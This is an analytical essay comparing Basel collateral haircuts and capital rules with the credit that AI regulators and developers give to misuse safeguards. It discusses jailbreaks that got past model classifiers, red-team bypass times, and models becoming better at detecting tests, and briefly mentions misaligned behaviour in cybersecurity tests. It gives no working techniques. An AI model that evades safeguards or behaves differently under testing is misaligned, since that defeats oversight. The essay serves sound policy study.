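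Gorton and Metrick's average counts each kind of collateral equally, because they had no data on how much of each the dealers used. An asset that nobody would lend against counts as a 100% haircut, even if it was a tiny part of the market. They also describe their results as correlations, since they had no model of the repo market that could establish cause. In *Was a run on repo the cause of the financial crisis*, the International Capital Market Association, a trade body whose members include repo dealers, credits the work with inspiring the idea of compulsory minimum haircuts but says its calibration has "fundamental flaws".

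Other lenders behaved differently. Krishnamurthy, Nagel and Orlov (2012), in *Sizing Up Repo*, studied repo lending by money market funds and securities lenders. Money market funds invest savers' cash in short-term debt. Securities lenders reinvest the cash they receive when they lend out shares and bonds. Together they lent $930 billion through repos in mid-2007, about two thirds of all repo lending from outside the dealer system. The study's haircut data come from the money funds' quarterly filings with the US securities regulator.

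The funds' average haircut on company bonds and private securitisations rose from 3–4% in 2007 to 5–7% in 2010. Even repos on US government bonds had an average haircut of at least 2%. But the amount lent fell sharply, from $151 billion in mid-2007 to about $2 billion in early 2009 for repos on private securitisations, and from $208 billion to $59 billion for repos on company bonds.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues attribute the contrast to differences between the lenders. A money fund is poorly equipped to sell an illiquid security and can hold only a limited amount of such assets, so it stops lending when it no longer trusts the collateral. Dealers know more about the securities and could still lend against them, but their own capital was shrinking, so they demanded larger haircuts. On this view, the 50% average reflects a shortage of dealers' capital more than a run by their creditors. The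 two studies also calculate their averages differently, since Krishnamurthy and colleagues weight each haircut by the size of the loan.

Repos from these lenders funded only 3% of private securitisations in mid-2007, which weakens the claim that a run on repo caused the crisis across the whole system. But the withdrawal had the greatest effect on the firms that relied most on private collateral, including Merrill Lynch, Morgan Stanley, Goldman Sachs and Citigroup. Krishnamurthy and colleagues accept that they can't tell how far the loss of repo funding caused those firms' trouble, and how far the firms relied on private collateral because they were already weak.

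The money funds' behaviour is more worrying for the Basel rules, because the formulas assume that the bank can sell the collateral within the holding period. The average haircut in the market data can stay moderate even when nearly all lending against an asset has stopped, because it includes only the loans that lenders still make. When there are no buyers, a larger haircut helps only if the asset eventually sells for something.

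A third set of figures comes from interviews with banks, brokers, fund managers and hedge funds in several financial centres. A group of central bankers published them in the Committee on the Global Financial System's *The role of margin requirements and haircuts in procyclicality* (2010). They give typical haircuts, in per cent, on securities financing for a fixed term:

| Collateral | Strongest borrowers, June 2007 | Strongest borrowers, June 2009 | Hedge funds and other unrated borrowers, June 2007 | Hedge funds and other unrated borrowers, June 2009 |
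|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company bonds, AAA and AA | 1 | 8 | 5 | 15 |
| Shares from G7 countries | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
| Structured products, AAA | 10 | 100 | 20 | 100 |

Haircuts on corporate bonds rose much more here than in Gorton and Metrick's data, probably because a fixed-term loan exposes the lender for longer than an overnight repo. These haircuts also depend heavily on the borrower, whereas the Basel haircut is the same for every borrower and the risk weight accounts for the borrower's credit risk.

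Share prices give a more direct test of the haircuts. In Gorton and Metrick's data, the main US share index fell by 18.3% in one week of 2008. The Basel II haircut on a repo in main-index shares was 10.6%, and today's 14.1% would also have been too small. Single shares would often have fallen further. A 99% standard allows losses to exceed the haircut in a few weeks per decade, so this week doesn't prove that the haircut was wrong. But counterparties are most likely to fail in such weeks, and a standard based only on price moves doesn't account for that.

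### How rising haircuts force sales

A haircut limits how much an investor can borrow. A hedge fund with 10 of its own money can hold 100 of bonds at a haircut of 10%, borrowing the other 90. If lenders raise the haircut to 20%, it can hold only 50, so it must sell half its bonds even if their price has not changed. If the price has also fallen by 5%, the fund has 5 of its own money left and can hold only 25.

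Those sales push prices down further, which raises measured volatility and gives lenders a reason to increase haircuts again. The opposite happens in a boom, when low volatility brings low haircuts and more borrowing. Economists call this procyclicality, because lenders' rules or habits amplify the economic cycle. The Bank of Canada (2009) made the same argument about margins, the investor's own money as a share of the assets it buys on credit.

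According to the Committee on the Global Financial System, competition strongly influenced haircuts in good times, and lenders that used value-at-risk models usually based them on only one year of price data. When conditions worsened, lenders often reduced the amount they would lend to each borrower before they raised haircuts.

Falling collateral prices can force sales even when haircuts don't change. In September 2022 the British government announced large tax cuts without saying how it would pay for them, and the yield on 30-year government bonds (gilts) rose by about 0.35 percentage points on each of two days. Each rise cut the price of a typical 30-year gilt by roughly 6%. Pension funds had borrowed against gilts through specialised investment funds, and lenders called for more collateral as prices fell. The funds sold gilts to raise cash, which lowered prices again. The Bank of England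 stopped the spiral by buying £19.3 billion of gilts over about two weeks.

The Basel haircut for a repo on long gilts is 2.8%, based on a five-day holding period. On one day, long gilts fell by about twice that much. The recalibration had not changed this haircut.

The supervisory haircuts don't rise automatically with volatility, whereas banks' own estimates would have. This is an advantage in a crisis, because a fixed haircut gives banks no new reason to cut lending just as prices fall. The exception is when an agency downgrades a bond, which can still make its haircut jump.

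A supervisory haircut determines how much capital the bank must hold, not how much it can lend against the collateral. For example, a bank can lend a hedge fund 100 against 100 of four-year AA company bonds. With a supervisory haircut of 2.83% for a five-day holding period, the exposure is 2.83. At a risk weight of 100%, the capital requirement is only 0.23, which does little to discourage the bank from lending with no haircut of its own.

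Minimum haircut floors deal with this gap. The Financial Stability Board drew them up and the Basel Committee added them to its framework. They apply when a bank lends to a less regulated firm, such as a hedge fund, against securities other than government bonds, and the deal does not go through a clearing house. The main floors are as follows:

| Collateral | Minimum haircut |
|---|---|
| Company bonds, depending on maturity | 0.5% to 4% |
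| Securitisations, depending on maturity | 1% to 7% |
| Main-index shares | 6% |
| Other assets covered | 10% |

If the borrower posts less collateral than the floor requires, the bank must calculate capital as if it had none. The floor for four-year company bonds is 1.5%. A bank lending 100 against 101 of these bonds, rated AA, would therefore need 8 of capital, but only about 0.11 if it lent against 101.5, so few banks would knowingly accept the smaller amount of collateral.

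The floors are low, though. In June 2007, near the peak of the boom, hedge funds typically faced haircuts above the floors, at 5% on AA and AAA company bonds and 20% on both G7 shares and AAA structured products. On those figures, the floors would have constrained only the most aggressive lenders and done little to slow the growth of borrowing before the crisis. They would not have applied to gilts in 2022.

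Higher floors would bind more often, but the Committee on the Global Financial System warned that lenders could still loosen or tighten credit by changing credit limits, eligible collateral or the length of loans. Repos did get shorter in Krishnamurthy and colleagues' sample, where nine out of ten ran for 120 business days or less in 2007 and for 20 or less later. A borrower that must renew its loans every few weeks is more exposed to a panic, even if its haircut stays the same.

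The Committee on the Global Financial System therefore recommended that regulators consider capital requirements on securities financing that stay fairly stable through the cycle. It also suggested an extra charge that authorities could raise in a boom and lower in a slump. The European Systemic Risk Board, which watches for threats to the EU's financial system, examined such tools in *The macroprudential use of margins and haircuts* (2017) and found practical problems that needed more work. One difficulty is that authorities must recognise a boom while it is happening and raise the charge when recent losses give them the least evidence for doing so.

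The question matters more now that collateral is more widely used. The ESRB's *Mitigating the procyclicality of margins and haircuts in derivatives markets* (2020) points out that reforms since the crisis have put most derivatives under collateral requirements or moved them to clearing houses. Those reforms reduce losses when a counterparty fails, but a sudden price move now triggers more demands for collateral at the same time.

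### Evidence that banks bought capital relief

The rules are designed to let banks lower their capital requirements by buying protection. A bank exploits them only when the capital relief is larger than the reduction in risk justifies. Evidence that banks buy protection to lower their requirements is common, but evidence of exploitation is harder to find because it depends on knowing the true risk, which is what the capital formula is meant to measure.

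The clearest large case before the crisis involved protection that banks gave rather than bought. Banks set up separate companies to buy loans and securities, funded by asset-backed commercial paper, a form of short-term debt. The sponsoring bank usually promised to provide cash if investors stopped renewing the debt. Under the 1988 Accord, a promise to lend for up to a year required no capital. A bank with 100 of company loans on its own books needed 8 of capital, but it needed none if it moved the loans to such a company and backed them with a 364-day promise. Basel II later counted 20% of the value of short promises, which would have raised the requirement to 1.6.

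Asset-backed commercial paper funded 23% of private securitisations in mid-2007, according to Krishnamurthy and colleagues, and the amount outstanding fell by $662 billion by early 2009. Many of the assets then returned to the sponsoring banks' balance sheets, so the banks had kept much of the risk without holding capital for it. Krishnamurthy and colleagues argue that the boom and the collapse were concentrated in this part of the market, where regulated banks backed the debt, and that this supports the view that banks were avoiding capital rules.

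The pattern fits that explanation but isn't enough to establish it. European banks were especially active in the market, but Krishnamurthy and colleagues note that this also fits theories about a worldwide demand for safe assets and a surplus of bank lending. To separate these causes, a researcher would need to compare similar banks under different capital rules, or the same banks before and after the rules changed.

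Credit derivatives give more direct evidence of motive. The insurer AIG reported that it had $527 billion of its main class of credit default swaps outstanding at the end of 2007, including $379 billion written to give banks, mainly in Europe, capital relief. In Gorton and Metrick's data, the average annual cost of protection against default by the bond insurer MBIA rose from 0.24% of the amount covered in the first half of 2007 to 16.6% in 2008.

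A seller's account of why its customers bought protection is strong evidence of their purpose, but not of how much risk the protection removed. That depends on whether the seller could have paid if many borrowers had defaulted together, which government rescues kept from being tested. The cost of insuring against a protection seller's default shows that the market's view of the seller can worsen very quickly, while the buyer's risk weight may change only when a rating agency changes the seller's rating.

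The same difficulty affects the evidence on synthetic risk transfers, which pass some of a bank's loan losses to investors. Capital relief is a central attraction, but the size of the market is consistent either with investors taking real risk at a fair price or with banks getting too much relief for losses that investors are unlikely to bear. Only a severe downturn could show which is true, because it would reveal how losses are divided between banks and investors.

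Banks can also exploit the rules by choosing whichever permitted method requires the least capital. The Basel Committee treated this cherry-picking as a flaw in the old rules but did not estimate how much capital it had saved banks. A supervisor could measure the saving fairly easily by recalculating each bank's requirement under every method it was allowed to use. If banks consistently chose the method with the lowest requirement, that would show they were responding to the rules, though some might also have chosen the method that best fitted their business.

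### The output floor

The standardised approach no longer allows models, but banks that use internal ratings can still estimate many risks themselves, and some can model their repo exposures. In 2014 the Basel Committee wanted a floor under these banks' results because banks with similar loans were reporting very different risk-weighted assets, and because some models might produce capital requirements that were too low.

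The Committee agreed the final version, called the output floor, in December 2017. A bank's total risk-weighted assets can't be lower than 72.5% of what they would be under the standardised methods. The Committee's timetable raises the floor from 50% in 2023 to 72.5% in 2028, though national timetables differ. The standardised calculation applies the supervisory haircuts to collateral, so these haircuts now limit the relief even at banks that never use them for their main figures.

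Suppose the company's loan of 100 belongs to a bank whose models give total risk-weighted assets of 700, of which this loan accounts for 80. The standardised total is 1,000, so the floor is 725 and the bank must use that figure. The company can pledge either invoices worth 80, which only the internal ratings method recognises, or four-year AA bonds worth 80, which both methods recognise:

| Collateral for the loan | Modelled total | Floor | Total the bank must use |
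|---|---|---|---|
| None | 700.0 | 725.0 | 725.0 |
| Invoices worth 80 | 680.8 | 725.0 | 725.0 |
| AA bonds worth 80 | 639.6 | 670.3 | 670.3 |

The invoices reduce the modelled total by 19.2 but do not lower the bank's required capital, because the floor does not change. The bonds reduce the bank's risk-weighted assets by 54.7 and its required capital by 4.38.

Four industry associations (IIF, GFMA, ISDA and IACPM) opposed floors before the Committee had settled the level. They argued that a simple floor could make capital less sensitive to risk, and that regulators should fix particular faults in models instead. A survey of 17 banks supported their concern about safe borrowers. For the highest-rated large companies, the standardised weights proposed at the time gave risk-weighted assets about 550% higher than the benchmark for internal models, even in countries that allowed agencies' ratings.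 For a bank that lent only to such companies, a 72.5% floor would multiply the modelled requirement by about 4.7.

Most banks have a more varied set of assets, and the floor applies to the total, so a large gap on safe companies can be offset by a small one elsewhere. That softens the effect on careful lenders, but it also means a bank whose total is comfortably above the floor can keep the full benefit of a model's overoptimistic estimate for one group of loans. The size of the gap doesn't show which method is wrong, because highly rated companies default so rarely that even several decades of data contain few cases. A small change in the estimated default rate can also greatly raise or lower the modelled requirement.

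## What credit AI rules and developers now give for safeguards

Good collateral changes only how much capital a bank must hold. The bank still answers to the same supervisor under the same rules. AI rules similarly separate the decision to designate a model for extra duties from the decision about what its developer must then do, including when and to whom it may release the model. Safeguards currently affect only the second decision, where they count for a lot, but no rule sets how much credit they receive.

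### Designation in the European Union

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". These models could do large-scale harm because they are at least as capable as the most advanced ones. Capabilities are hard to measure, so the Act presumes that a model is this capable if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic).

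For a standard language model, training takes roughly six operations per parameter (a number the model learns) for each token (a word or piece of a word in the training text). A model with 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of text therefore needs:

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 1.8 × 10²⁵

The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will cross the threshold. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission expects the developer to estimate whether the model will cross it before the main training run starts, since the developer has to reserve the computing power in advance.

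Suppose this developer also has a filter that blocks requests for help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. It may argue in its notification that the model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk, but under paragraph 40 of the guidelines it can't rely on the filter to show this. Mitigations "already or planned to be implemented" can't take a model out of the systemic-risk class, because the model still poses risks that the developer must keep assessing and mitigating. The same paragraph lets the developer count the filter towards its duty to mitigate those risks under Article 55(1).

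The developer can still argue that its model isn't among the most advanced. It bears the burden of proof and must support the claim with benchmark results or forecasts. The model's size, training data and training methods can also help its case. The Commission considers how far the compute exceeds the threshold. It compares the model with the leading models at the time of notification, so a model just over the threshold has a better chance each year as the leading models improve.

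A safeguard can be hard to distinguish from a missing capability. If the developer removed most virology texts before training, the model might never learn the dangerous material, and the guidelines treat data selection as relevant to capability. But the test compares the model's overall capabilities with those of the most advanced models, so a model that knew little virology but matched them at everything else would probably stay in the class.

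The duties still apply while a developer contests the classification. If the Commission accepts the developer's arguments, the duties end on the day it informs the developer. The developer must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially. The Commission can also designate a model itself if it finds that a model below the threshold has equivalent capabilities or impact, or if the developer of a model that belongs in the class failed to notify it. A developer whose model was designated for equivalent capabilities or impact can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. The guidelines' passage on reassessment doesn't repeat the exclusion of mitigations, but the reasoning in paragraph 40 seems to apply there too.

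The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out how the Commission will enforce the AI Act, but only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. In May 2026, the official download page still offered only the July 2025 text. The Act's duties for these providers have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were already on the market when the duties began into compliance.

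### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act also use a training-compute threshold, set at ten times the EU's. The model in the example would therefore be subject to the EU's extra duties but not to either state law.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended |
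|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Developers with the main duties | All | Annual revenue above $500 million | Annual revenue above $500 million |
| Can the developer contest its status? | Yes, but not by citing safeguards | No special procedure | No special procedure |
| Main duty on safeguards | Assess and mitigate systemic risks | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
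| Reporting of serious incidents | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Start | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

Under SB 53, a large developer must explain in its framework how it tests for catastrophic risk and how it reviews whether its mitigations are adequate before it releases a model or uses one extensively inside the company. The developer decides what counts as adequate. The state can fine it for breaking its published framework, but not for choosing a lenient one.

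New York's legislature went further in June 2025, when it passed a version of the RAISE Act that barred large developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. To apply that rule, the state would have had to decide how much risk a developer's safeguards removed. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that dropped the ban and brought the law close to California's. The amendments also put a new AI office inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks.

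### Should safeguards affect designation?

The Commission is the clearest supporter of designating models on capability alone. The timing of notification supports this approach, because a developer has to notify the Commission when the model may not yet exist and any misuse filter is still an untested plan. A model can also keep its capability after losing its safeguards. If someone steals its weights (the learned numbers that make it work), they can run it without the filter on the developer's servers.

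Another problem is that if a good filter took a model out of the class, its developer would no longer have a legal duty to maintain the filter, because the duty to keep mitigating systemic risk applies only to models in the class. The Commission already requires developers to notify it again when the facts behind an exemption change, and it could treat the removal of a filter as such a change. That would reduce the problem, but the Commission would still have to find out about the removal, and a filter can get worse without anyone removing it.

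The case for looking at actual risk is that capability and compute are both poor guides to harm. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, made a version of this argument in September 2024, when he vetoed SB 1047. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models and ignored whether anyone would use them in high-risk settings. A year later he signed SB 53, which also has a compute threshold. The main difference is that SB 1047 would have made developers above the threshold take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, while SB 53 mostly requires them to publish and report. SB 53's lighter requirements make a crude threshold easier to accept.

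Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, also thinks that risk depends on safeguards. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that the safeguards developers choose, and how they test them, determine whether people can misuse an AI system for cyberattacks or biological weapons. But his proposals concern what a developer may train or release. He doesn't ask regulators to exempt well-protected models from designation, so his proposals are compatible with the Commission's position.

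Amodei discusses two ways for governments to slow AI development. They could limit the computing power that companies use for AI research, or block models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei is open to both but prefers the second because it gives companies a reason to build safer technology. This incentive is the best argument for giving credit for safeguards, because a developer that gains nothing from a better filter will build one only as good as its customers, insurers or conscience require.

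Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, prefers the limit on computing power. Lifland's forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, supports giving governments the power to block a release, but expects contested judgement calls because the science of risk assessment is still weak. A regulator can measure computing power without first deciding whether a safeguard works. The disagreement is over whether anyone can yet measure safeguards well enough to make permission depend on them.

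Safeguards don't need to count the same way in designating a model as in permitting its release, because the consequences of an error differ. If a safe model is wrongly designated, its developer has to do some testing and paperwork, but people could die if a dangerous model is wrongly permitted.

### Release decisions under the Code of Practice and company frameworks

A developer in the EU's systemic-risk class can show that it meets its duties by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, or by other means the European Commission accepts as adequate. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed the Code, and Meta declined.

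The Code's safety chapter makes a model's release depend on its safeguards. The developer divides each systemic risk into tiers, which it must define by capability. It then assesses which tier the model has reached and what risk remains after mitigation. It may release the model only if it finds the remaining risk acceptable, after allowing a safety margin.

The margin has to cover possible gains in capability after the assessment, tests that understate what the model can do, and the chance that people get around the mitigations. It serves the same purpose as a haircut, but the Code sets no figure for it. Two developers with the same filter and the same test results could choose very different margins, and the Commission would have to judge each margin by the developer's reasons for it.

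Company frameworks follow a similar pattern. Before OpenAI releases a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field, its April 2025 Preparedness Framework requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. A model with "Critical" capability also needs these safeguards during development. Google DeepMind's September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework requires a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before general release of a model that reaches certain capability levels. At both companies, the people who approve the argument work for the company that wants to sell the model.

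OpenAI's framework also allows it to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This has some logic, because holding back one model prevents less harm when a similar one is already available. But it means a safeguard can receive more credit because another company was careless, even if it works no better than before.

### Anthropic's releases in 2026

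Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026) describes one underlying model offered as two products with different safeguards. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, and anyone can use it. Organisations that want Mythos for cybersecurity or biomedical research must apply through a verification programme.

Fable's safeguards let the company offer it on the general market, which is commercially valuable. Mythos has more permissive safeguards, and the company relies more on knowing who the users are. The EU guidelines treat all the work a developer does on a model after its main training run as part of the same model, so Fable and Mythos would share one classification regardless of how their filters differ.

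Anthropic decides how much protection a model needs based on what the model can do. Its *System Card* (2026) for the previous version, Fable 5.1, explains that the company chose a wider safety margin because the model had become better at cybersecurity tasks. As a result, its classifiers, the small AI systems that detect and block risky requests, would continue to block some harmless ones. On biology, the company judged with some uncertainty that the model could help a person with basic training make a known weapon but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a new one. It kept the biological safeguards it had used for Fable 5.

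Three weeks after the release of Fable 5.2, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. Johnson quotes Amodei's explanation that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Anthropic had also limited its own staff's use of one model while it tested the model further and strengthened monitoring.

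The release pause is separate from the delay of at least six weeks in training the next model, which Amodei announced in the same essay. The two are easy to confuse. The headline of Nolan (2026), *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, refers to the release, but the report is mainly about training. Rojas (2026), *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, distinguishes the two and notes that customers can still use all existing models, including Fable 5.2.

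Keeping Fable 5.2 on sale while holding back its successors is consistent. A filter that misses one dangerous request in 1,000 may be good enough for a model whose answer would help an attacker slightly, but not for one whose answer would be enough to do the damage. So a safeguard's credit can fall when the underlying model improves, even if the safeguard works as well as before.

The pause, which Amodei calls costly, is some evidence that Anthropic's process can lead the company to hold back. It is weaker evidence that the standard is right, because the company wrote the standard, ran the tests and can change either. An earlier decision raises the same doubt because it was made so quickly. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the company had considered existing safeguards insufficient for a model of this class, then released a public version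 less than three months later. Either the safeguards had improved a great deal or the company had become more willing to rely on them, and an outsider would need the test results from both dates to tell which.

### How reliably safeguards work

Anthropic released that public version, Fable 5, on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals. To comply, Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that the government had acted because it had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting the model to answer requests that its safeguards should block.

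Anthropic, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations had spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the safeguards. None had found a universal jailbreak, one that opens up a wide range of dangerous capabilities. The jailbreak that worried the government was narrower. In a demonstration that Anthropic reviewed, it exposed a few minor software flaws that were already known. Anthropic said other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak.

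Both sides could be right, because the government had evidence that a safeguard had failed, while Anthropic was arguing that the failure gave attackers little they didn't already have. A regulator who wants to give credit for safeguards has to decide whether to measure failures or how much those failures help attackers. At the time, the industry had no standard definition even of a universal jailbreak. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that Anthropic has since worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common framework for grading how serious a jailbreak is.

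The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier that, according to Anthropic, blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic also said that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, had called the new safeguards "extraordinarily strong".

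The 99% is a block rate, the share of harmful requests in a test that the classifier stops. A block rate is easy to understand and compare, but it applies only to the kinds of request in the test. This test covered a technique that the developer already knew about and had built the classifier to stop, so the 99% doesn't measure how well the classifier would do against a technique that nobody has reported.

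A block rate also means little without the false-positive rate, the share of harmless requests that the filter blocks by mistake. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a filter blocks 99% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it blocks 99 of the 100 harmful ones and 9,999 harmless ones, so only about 1% of the blocked requests are harmful. Anthropic admitted that its new classifier flagged harmless coding requests more often. Pressure from annoyed customers gives a developer a reason to loosen such a filter, which may lower the block rate even if attackers have learned nothing new.

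Hours of expert testing instead measure how much effort a bypass takes. If testers work for 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, and discoveries come at random, the true rate could still be as high as one per 1,000 hours at the usual 95% confidence level. Even a rate that low may still matter once the model is public, because 10,000 people could each spend an hour trying on the first day. Most would be less skilled than the testers, but they could share what they found.

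In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute compared how long its experts needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in two models released six months apart. The earlier model took about ten minutes and the later one more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long. Still, the institute had found a way past the safeguards of every system it had tested. These results support giving safeguards some credit, since effort deters many people, but they don't support treating safeguards as certain to work.

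Protection also varies widely between developers. In September 2025, CAISI reported that the most secure DeepSeek model it had tested complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American reference models. The models tested are now old, so the figures are a poor guide to either country's current products, but they show that a regulator couldn't give every refusal-trained model the same credit for that training.

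The second *International AI Safety Report*, which a group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published in February 2026, reached a similar view. It found that safeguards were improving but still had significant limitations, and recommended layering them so that one failure would not be enough to cause harm. It also warned that tests before release don't reliably predict how a system will behave in use, partly because models have become better at detecting tests. That ability matters more for safeguards trained into a model than for a separate filter, which works the same way whether or not the model detects a test.

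The miss rates of layered safeguards can be multiplied only if the layers fail independently. Two filters that each miss 1% of harmful requests would together miss 0.01% if their errors were unrelated, but 1% if they always missed the same requests. Filters from one developer, trained on similar examples, are likely to share some blind spots. A regulator would need test results for the combined safeguards, because separate results for each layer can't show how much their misses overlap.

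All of these results go out of date quickly. The *International AI Safety Report* appeared four months before Fable 5, and Anthropic then released three versions of Fable in five months, changing the safeguards along the way. In the system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic does not expect any safeguard to be final and suspects that no developer can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks.

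The EU's Code of Practice requires developers to update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months, and sooner if something undermines the original reasons for release. At the pace of releases in 2026, a developer could launch and replace a version between six-month updates. Most of the protection therefore depends on the early updates, and the developer is usually the first to know when one is due.

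## Testing Basel designs as templates for discounting AI safeguards

Bank supervisors already have several methods for setting the kind of safety margin that the EU's Code of Practice leaves to developers. Most of these methods rely on market prices, so a regulator would need to check each one before applying it to a misuse filter.

### Red-team hours as a haircut

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) matches six Basel III mechanisms to possible AI equivalents. The proposal covers models that developers use internally, not the products they sell. Each model gets scores for how much damage it could do, how much expert testing it has had, and how consistently it behaves under pressure. Poor scores lead to stricter controls, such as cutting the model off from outside networks or freezing its number of users.

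The testing score comes closest to a Basel haircut. A red team is a group of experts who try to defeat a model's safeguards, and the formula adds up their hours:

Weighted hours = Σ h × ι × α

Here h is the number of hours each group of testers spent, ι is a weight of up to 1 for their independence from the developer, and α is a weight for their access to the model:

| Access | α |
|---|---|
| The model's weights and internal workings | 1.0 |
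| Permission to fine-tune the model (train it further) | 0.7 |
| The developer's online service, with raised usage limits | 0.4 |
| The ordinary online service only | 0.2 |

Mehta describes the score as also reflecting the testers' skill, but the formula has no term for it. In the paper's example, 1,680 hours of testing count as only 588:

| Testers | Hours | Independence | Access | Weighted hours |
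|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own red team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractors | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| A national AI safety institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |

The riskiest models need 1,000 weighted hours, so this one is 412 short. To close the gap, the institute would need another 1,030 hours at its current level of access, or 364 with full access. The formula therefore gives developers a reason to open their models to outsiders. But the developer could also close the gap with about 1,370 more hours from its own staff, because the formula sets no minimum for independent testing.

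Mehta calls the access weights illustrative placeholders, and the paper reports no experiments. It likens the score to a volatility haircut because a model with less testing must carry larger safety buffers. Both adjust for risk in the same direction, but a Basel haircut reflects how far prices have fallen, while this score counts testing effort regardless of what the testers found. Two models tested for 588 weighted hours get the same score even if one resisted every attack and the other gave way in the first ten minutes. The separate score for consistent behaviour would capture some of that difference.

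The paper acknowledges limits to the analogy. Auditors cannot check a model's capability against a set of accounts, as they can a bank's assets, and no market continually reprices a developer's risk. AI capabilities change within weeks or quarters, whereas credit cycles take years. A central bank can lend to banks when their buffers fail, but nothing comparable exists for a dangerous AI system that has already spread. Mehta also accepts that ratios and tiers might falsely reassure people by looking rigorous. The paper therefore treats the scores as measurements that pilot exercises could calibrate or disprove. This is a good reason to run a pilot, but it does not yet justify relaxing a rule for a developer with a high score.

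### Insurers' discounts and safety cases

Insurers face a similar pricing problem. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a premium for AI agents, which are systems that plan and act with little supervision. The premium starts with the expected loss (severity × probability × usage). The insurer then adjusts it for the system's design, the customer's industry and the chance that many customers suffer losses at once. Good safeguards reduce the premium through the design adjustment. Nuclear insurers already vary premiums by up to about 40% based on engineers' safety reports, and cyber insurers give discounts of up to 25% for strong security.

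Because AI loss records are scarce, the proposal uses test results. Tests under normal conditions estimate how often a system fails, and red teaming estimates how badly. Trout and colleagues want insurers to repeat the tests often, for example every quarter, and to charge customers less if they give testers deeper access.

Their evidence that insurers' checks reduce losses is mixed. They point to the wide gap between the cyber insurers with the lowest claims relative to premiums and those with the highest, but sorting insurers by results always produces a gap. A more useful German survey found that cyber losses at insured firms rose by about 70% over four years, compared with 250% across the economy, although firms that buy insurance may have been more careful to begin with.

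A larger difficulty for a regulator is that insurers would leave some losses uncovered. Trout and colleagues recommend that policies exclude failures of the underlying AI model, because three companies supply over 80% of the market and one defect could hit thousands of customers at once. They also expect private insurers to be unable to cover the very largest catastrophes, which are the losses that rules on advanced models exist to prevent. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) suggests filling that gap with compulsory cover from a specialised insurer, ideally one that the developers own jointly. Developers could not use a "pure captive", an insurer that belongs to the company it insures. An insurer with its own money at stake has a stronger reason to examine a safeguard than a tester on a fixed fee.

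Safety-case researchers try to turn test results into an estimate of harm. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which experts write a representative set of harmful requests and a red team tries to get them answered. The developer records how long each tester takes and adds time for the accounts that attackers would lose to bans. The last step is to estimate how many would-be attackers would put up with the delay.

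Suppose a dangerous project takes a novice 60 days with an unprotected model, and the safeguards add 90. If only a quarter of the people willing to spend 60 days would spend 150, the safeguards remove roughly three quarters of the risk from such projects. This estimate is closer to what a regulator wants to know than the share of requests a filter blocks. But it depends on experts' guesses about attackers' patience, and Clymer and colleagues call it a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly says that red teaming can measure how hard a dangerous capability is to reach, but that relating this to overall risk needs more research.

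### Eligibility tests and closed lists

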